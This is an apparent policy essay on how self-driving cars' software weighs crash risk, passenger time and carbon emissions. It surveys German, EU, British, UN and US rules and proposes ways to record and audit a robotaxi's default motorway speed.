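Even a perfect carbon tax wouldn't determine how fast a car should go, because the speed calculation needs a value for the passenger's time as well as a price for energy. The software has to assume a value for time until the passenger gives one. The tax also has no effect on a planner that leaves energy out of its calculation. If the manufacturer sets the speed and the owner pays for the fuel, a higher tax raises the owner's bill but doesn't change how the car drives, unless the owner finds and changes the setting. Somebody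 therefore has to choose a default, and the planner should take the current price of fuel or electricity as an input.

### Legal limits with choice inside them

The three candidates don't have to compete for every setting. The arguments above suggest a division along these lines.

| Decision | Who should make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest crash risk the car may impose on people outside it | State | They didn't choose the car, and competition would push the risk up |
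| How the software stays within that risk | Manufacturer | It knows the sensors and brakes, and can update them quickly |
| Whether to accept extra risk to protect others | Owner, when travelling alone | It is mostly the owner's own life |
| Price of carbon | State, through fuel and electricity | It reaches every car and every kind of trip |
| Default cruising speed | Manufacturer, using a published carbon value | Many people never change a default |
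| How much of a hurry to be in today | Passenger, within the legal limits | Nobody else knows |
| Cutting through residential streets | City | Residents bear the noise and danger |

For crash risk, this amounts to an ethical knob that turns only toward altruism. The law could cap the weight on the passenger's life at 0.5 and allow any lower setting. Millar's old woman could still choose to protect the child, but nobody could buy a car programmed to give its owner's life as much weight as the lives of nineteen pedestrians. An owner shouldn't be able to accept extra risk on her guests' behalf, so the knob would return to 0.5 whenever somebody else was on board.

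The limit also removes the incentive in Johanna's table, because the selfish row is no longer available. Companies can still compete within the limit, but to a lesser extent. If the state allows a risk of 10 in a billion to a cyclist, companies will be tempted to use all of it, so the limit has to be one that people would accept as the normal level.

Owners can have more freedom over speed, as long as they pay for its effects. Tesla's speed profiles already offer the choice, though Tesla sets no carbon price on the faster ones. A robotaxi company could run the motorway trip at 110 km/h by default and let the passenger pay to go at 130. With untaxed petrol and a carbon value of $260 a tonne, the extra charge would be $1.24 for fuel and $0.83 for carbon. Anyone who values the 8.4 minutes saved at more than $2.07, or about $15 an hour, would pay it. The company would have to spend the 83 cents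 on removing carbon dioxide or give it to a public fund, because otherwise it would profit from harming people who had no part in the sale.

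## What laws and standards already settle

Governments have already made some of these choices. As of December 2026, the EU bars a car from using age or sex to decide whom to harm in a crash, and several authorities want cars to be at least as safe as a good human driver. Manufacturers still choose most of the other weights, and none of the approval rules below requires a car to save energy.

| Choice | Germany | European Union | Britain (draft) | United States (federal) |
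|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing lives by personal traits in a crash | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule | No rule |
| Putting occupants ahead of people outside | No rule in the 2021 law | Forbidden | No disproportionate extra risk for any group | No rule |
| Minimum level of safety | Avoid and reduce harm | No riskier than comparable manual driving | Careful and competent human driver | Vehicle standards, plus recalls for safety defects |
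| Energy used by driving style | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### Germany's priority for human life

In 2017 a German government commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. It ranked preventing injury to people above preventing property damage or harm to animals. It also thought that nobody could write a standard answer to a true dilemma between one life and another.

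The commission's rule against distinguishing between people by personal features also forbids offsetting victims against each other, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them. These clauses are hard to apply together. In Berkey's example of the bus on the cliff road, steering the car into the wall reduces the number of deaths, but also looks a lot like offsetting one person against 31.

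The commission could only advise, but Parliament made part of its advice binding in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move these cars from trials into regular service, at first within fixed operating areas. Section 1e of the amended Act requires an accident-avoidance system with three properties.

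1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each one is, with human life having the highest priority.
3. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight them by personal traits.

This rules out a planner that learned from the Moral Machine to spare the young. It doesn't settle whether two lives count for more than one, whether a passenger's life counts the same as a pedestrian's, or whether preventing a bruise to a pedestrian matters more than preventing a wrecked shop front. Gerdes and Thornton would favour the pedestrian in that last case.

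The ban on using personal traits also applies only when the car can't avoid endangering somebody's life, so it doesn't cover routinely driving slightly closer to small cars than to lorries. Vehicle size isn't a personal trait either, even if the people in small cars tend to be poorer.

German law is stricter than Californian practice about breaking traffic rules. In Germany, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a rule must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human Technical Supervisor, who may approve it remotely. A Waymo in San Francisco goes round a delivery truck without human approval, but a driverless car in Munich would need that approval if it had to cross a solid line to do so.

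The German constitution also requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. Parliament did not assign any of this duty to the planner in the 2021 law.

### The European Union's approval rules

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. Jean-François Bonnefon, whose surveys found that people were reluctant to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, chaired the group. The recommendations cover road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, but none is about emissions. The group recommended that cars help to correct existing inequalities in vulnerability among road users, for example by behaving differently around cyclists, and that authorities be able to audit the algorithms.

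Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, and they designed the Munich planner to fit the group's recommendations. This shows that a team can turn the recommendations into software, but a team that chose quite different weights could also claim to follow them.

The binding text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the conditions for approving a driverless vehicle's automated driving system. A manufacturer must show that its system is free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable conditions.

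The technical requirements in the second annex of the EU regulation repeat the German law's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. They go further by forbidding a system from subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to those of people inside. On the ethical knob, this caps the weight on the passenger's life at 0.5. A company therefore could not lawfully sell an approved system with an egoistic setting for emergencies, even if customers would pay for it.

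For ordinary driving, the definition of unreasonable risk matters more, and it is looser. If automation cut deaths among car occupants in a city from 100 a year to 40 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 11, total deaths would fall from 110 to 51. The fleet would easily pass a test of overall risk, even though more cyclists would die. Koopman and Widen describe this problem with net figures.

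Under the regulation, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. A per-hour criterion has the odd effect of allowing more deaths per trip at lower cruising speeds, because the trip takes longer. On the 100 km motorway trip, it would allow 0.91 deaths per 10 million trips at 110 km/h and 0.77 at 130 km/h. A regulator who wants to compare speeds should count deaths per trip or per kilometre.

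Route choice falls outside these rules. The European Commission defines the driving task as steering, braking, planning manoeuvres and similar functions, and excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints". The approval authority therefore would not look at whether a car cuts through a residential street, although member states can still regulate traffic and could close the street.

The rules apply to few cars so far. Under the EU's scheme for small production runs, companies can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and the cap is to be lifted first for cars that park themselves, according to Europalov. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it leaves most requirements for vehicles to the law on vehicle approval.

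Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, argue that no technology or policy can maximise everyone's fundamental rights at once, so legislators should decide which rights come first, after consulting the groups affected. Lütge also sat on the German commission. The EU has followed this recommendation on personal traits and on occupants versus people outside the vehicle, but it has left companies to decide how much a pedestrian's safety counts against a passenger's time.

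### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Before a company can put a self-driving car on the road in Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. In judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) announced a consultation on a draft in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

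The Act requires the principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) adopt the lowest standard the Act allows, safety equal to that of such drivers, and treat it as a minimum.

Choosing that standard was a value judgment. A higher one might prevent more crashes per mile, but the government expects it would delay cars that could save lives. The government also chose this standard because nobody has defined a measurable one above careful and competent. It adds that an average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, so a careful and competent driver is already better than average. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

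The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. For example, the EU's indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet's true rate is below that, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 270 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 mph.

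The draft instead lists ten principles that describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards and driving predictably. Under the sixth, which is the closest to a rule about sharing risk, cars should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The fleet that caused one more cyclist's death while saving 60 people in cars might fail this test, although it would pass the EU's test of overall risk. The result depends largely on the meaning of "disproportionate", which the draft doesn't define. The fleet fails if no group may end up worse off, but the company could argue that it passes if a group's extra risk must be reasonable given everyone's gains.

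Under the tenth principle, developers who train cars on data from human drivers should take it from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in conditions comparable to British roads. A car trained on that data shouldn't learn to speed, but it could still learn to accelerate hard or ignore its fuel use, because a careful and competent driver may do both.

Traffic law nearly settles Baum's question on British motorways. The national limit is 70 mph (113 km/h), so the car can't lawfully travel at 130 km/h. The company would still have to choose between 110 and, say, 95 km/h.

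The government left explainability out of the principles, arguing that other parts of the framework can deal with it better. That may be true of crash investigations, but a minister who assesses only a vehicle's behaviour when authorising it may never learn why the company chose one lawful setting over another.

### A UN regulation still waiting to take effect

In June 2026 the United Nations' forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It approved two texts because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. The first is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The second, a global technical regulation, is for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. It takes effect only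 through each country's own rule-making.

The first text, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July. Countries in the agreement have six months to object, until the end of January 2027, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

Like the British draft, it requires cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The global technical regulation takes the same general approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case and keep monitoring its cars after they enter service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach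 with a single pass-or-fail measure of performance.

The manufacturer proposes what counts as safe enough, and the authority accepts or rejects its argument. This flexibility is useful because the technology changes every few months. But two authorities could accept cars that distribute risk in very different ways, and neither would have to publish the difference.

Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, regards the regulations as the start of an evolving framework rather than final proof that the technology is ready (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). China has told the forum that its national rules will build on the global text with more detailed provisions. The American delegate said in January that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment.

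### How the United States dropped its ethics passage

For a year, the US government had the most direct official guidance on the subject. In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to report on 15 topics, including ethical considerations. The agency noted that the aims of safety, mobility and legality can conflict, as when a car must cross a double yellow line to get round an obstacle. It asked manufacturers to develop their methods for resolving such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users, and to consider the effects on others.

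The policy was voluntary and contained no answers, but a company that followed it would have had to write down how it weighed a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time. In September 2017, the Department of Transportation replaced it with a version that covered 12 topics but not ethics, which the department called a matter for further research and discussion.

The federal government does not currently require approval for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and it can seek a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

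So NHTSA judges a value-laden rule after a company has put it on the road. Tesla's rolling stop was in use for more than a year before the recall. Recalls can remove a rule that is plainly too dangerous, but a rule that shifts a little risk from passengers to cyclists would probably never produce a recognisable defect.

States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to give the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which the officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could not do. Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. Both states expect the cars to obey traffic law, but neither prescribes how the software should weigh one person's risk against another's.

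### Why emission rules miss driving style

None of these texts makes emissions part of good driving. They define safety as protecting occupants and other road users from crashes. In Britain, environmental standards fall under type approval, a separate check that a vehicle meets its technical requirements. *AI4People* lists environmental wellbeing among its seven requirements, but its guidelines are advisory.

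Vehicle emission standards could fill the gap if their tests measured what the driving software does. The EU's official carbon dioxide figures, like US fuel-economy ratings, come from tests in which the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers. The EU schedule reaches about 131 km/h, and a human or robot driver has to stay within 2 km/h of it, so the car's own software can't improve the figure by choosing a lower speed.

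On the motorway trip, the petrol car emits about 179 grams per kilometre at 130 km/h and about 147 at 110. The 32-gram difference is about a third of the EU's average target for new cars, which is 93.6 grams per kilometre for 2025 to 2029. Two companies could sell the same car with those two default speeds and get the same official emissions figure.

The EU counts only exhaust emissions, so an electric car's official CO2 figure is zero grams at any speed. Making the car drive more gently therefore doesn't help the manufacturer meet its emissions target, even where the car's electricity comes from coal.

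There are two partial exceptions.

- The EU gives carmakers limited credits for "eco-innovations", whose savings the standard test misses. It has approved some functions that let a car coast with its engine off or idling, so credit for software isn't a strange idea. To claim a credit for a slower default speed, a manufacturer would have to show how often passengers leave it on.
- New petrol and diesel cars in the EU record how much fuel they use on the road, and manufacturers report the data. These figures do include the effect of driving style, but the EU still judges compliance by the laboratory result.

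In the United States, the 2026 reversal of the endangerment finding also ended the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Mersky had proposed that EPA start with credits for efficient automation, but EPA no longer has a greenhouse gas programme for cars in which to award them. Fuel-economy standards have a separate legal basis, but in 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero. US carmakers therefore have little regulatory reason to limit the energy their software uses, apart from what individual states can still require.

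Traffic law regulates driving style more directly. The Netherlands lowered its daytime motorway limit to 100 km/h in 2020 to reduce nitrogen pollution. Parts of Austria's motorway network have a 100 km/h limit for air quality, from which electric cars are exempt. An autonomous car that obeys these limits follows an environmental judgment made by the state, not by its manufacturer. The limits target local pollution rather than carbon dioxide, but they show that a state can regulate emissions through speed and vary the rule by energy source. Much of the German motorway network has no compulsory limit, only a recommended speed of 130 km/h, so the manufacturer has to choose how fast the car drives there.

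Some laws, by contrast, restrict slow driving. Germany forbids drivers from obstructing traffic by driving slowly without good reason. California has a similar rule, with exceptions for safety, hills and legal requirements but not for saving fuel. A car driving at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane would still overtake lorries doing 90 km/h and would hardly ever break these rules, whereas one driving at its most efficient speed of 42 km/h would break them constantly.

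### Recording a value choice

Because the law leaves so many choices open, a company needs a way to show what it chose and why. Two published standards help, though neither specifies which values are right.

IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, describes a process for building ethical concerns into the design of a system. The team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, what matters to them. The team ranks these values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. It records each decision in a value register and links it to the resulting requirement.

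For a default speed, the register might list the passenger's time, the safety of other road users and the welfare of people harmed by emissions. The last of these could lead to a requirement such as "on a clear motorway, the planner shall count carbon dioxide at the published price per tonne". Unlike "respect the climate", that is specific enough for an engineer to check in the software.

A company can follow the process carefully and still write a bad rule. For example, it may decide at the outset that only customers are affected, which leaves everyone else out. But the decision will at least be in the register, where a critic can find the omission.

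ISO 39003, from 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations in road safety for autonomous vehicles. It lists matters that designers should consider and keep under control, without prescribing the outcome of any decision or a technical method for reaching it. It is written for level 5 vehicles, which don't exist yet. A robotaxi company can use it as a checklist, but shouldn't present conformity as evidence that its cars share risk fairly.

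The safety case covers the crash-related part of the rule. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain, including measures that would reveal wrong assumptions after launch. A company that chose 110 km/h where most traffic does 130 would have to argue that cars coming up behind don't make the slower speed more dangerous. Its evidence might include simulated approaches at different closing speeds and a count of how often drivers behind brake hard.

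A safety case needn't cover climate effects, because emissions don't count as an unreasonable risk under the approval rules. The company would have to make its argument about climate effects in the value register or in a separate document structured like a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence.

### Auditing a default speed

Suppose a robotaxi company sets its petrol cars to drive at 110 km/h by default on clear motorways and lets passengers pay to go at 130. An outside auditor should be able to find out why the company chose 110 as the default and trace how that choice was carried through to the cars on the road.

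| Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Value register | Whose interests the company considered, and whom it left out |
| Calculation | Whether the stated values actually lead to 110 km/h |
| Decision record | Who approved the default, on what date, and what objections they heard |
| Software version and settings | Whether the approved default is the one installed in the cars |
| Simulation and track tests | Whether the car holds 110 when nothing obstructs it |
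| Road data | Actual speeds, fuel use, near misses and how often passengers change the setting |
| Update history | Whether any later change altered the speed, including by accident |

The calculation is the quickest way to find a problem. Suppose the company's documents list values of $260 for a tonne of carbon dioxide, $20 for an hour of a passenger's time and $13 million for a prevented death, and the car has a tenth of a human driver's crash risk. With one passenger, the slower 100 km trip costs $2.80 in time. It saves $1.24 in fuel, 83 cents in climate harm and 24 cents in crash risk, a total of $2.31, so by the company's own figures the slower default loses 49 cents a trip.

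The default may still be right, but the documents don't justify it. The company could raise its carbon value to about $415, or argue that passengers in a self-driving car lose less than about $16.50 from an hour's delay. It could also adopt Germany's higher value, which counts all generations equally, and accept that this would support slower driving elsewhere too. The auditor has no authority to choose between these reasons, but she can insist that the company pick one before she signs off, and check whether it uses the same figure for its other settings.

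She also has to test the car, because the documents might describe a planner the company no longer uses. Germany has a similar check for cybersecurity. Under the ordinance reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, the manufacturer supplies a vehicle free of charge, and the motor transport authority checks whether it contains the documented security measures. An auditor could check a default speed in the same way. If the planner is a neural network, she could infer the implied weights from the car's behaviour.

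Incident reports would be less useful here than for most rules. Authorities collect them after crashes, near misses or breaches of traffic law, and cruising unnecessarily fast is none of these. Lütge and colleagues recommend that each jurisdiction consider naming a body that may examine a car's code and data after a fatal accident. Nobody would call in that body over emissions, so the auditor needs regular access to speed and fuel records. A monthly summary by road type and speed limit would be enough to show whether the fleet keeps to its default, without revealing where any passenger went.

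A software update can make an audit out of date. The EU requires each approved system to have an identification number for the software that matters to its approval, so an authority can tell which version a car is running. A change to the software's carbon price might not count as relevant, because the approval covers safety. If it doesn't, the company could raise the default speed from 110 to 130 km/h without telling the authority. An auditor should ask for a fixed set of test drives after every update to the planner, its price settings or its prediction software, where Waymo's school-bus fault began.
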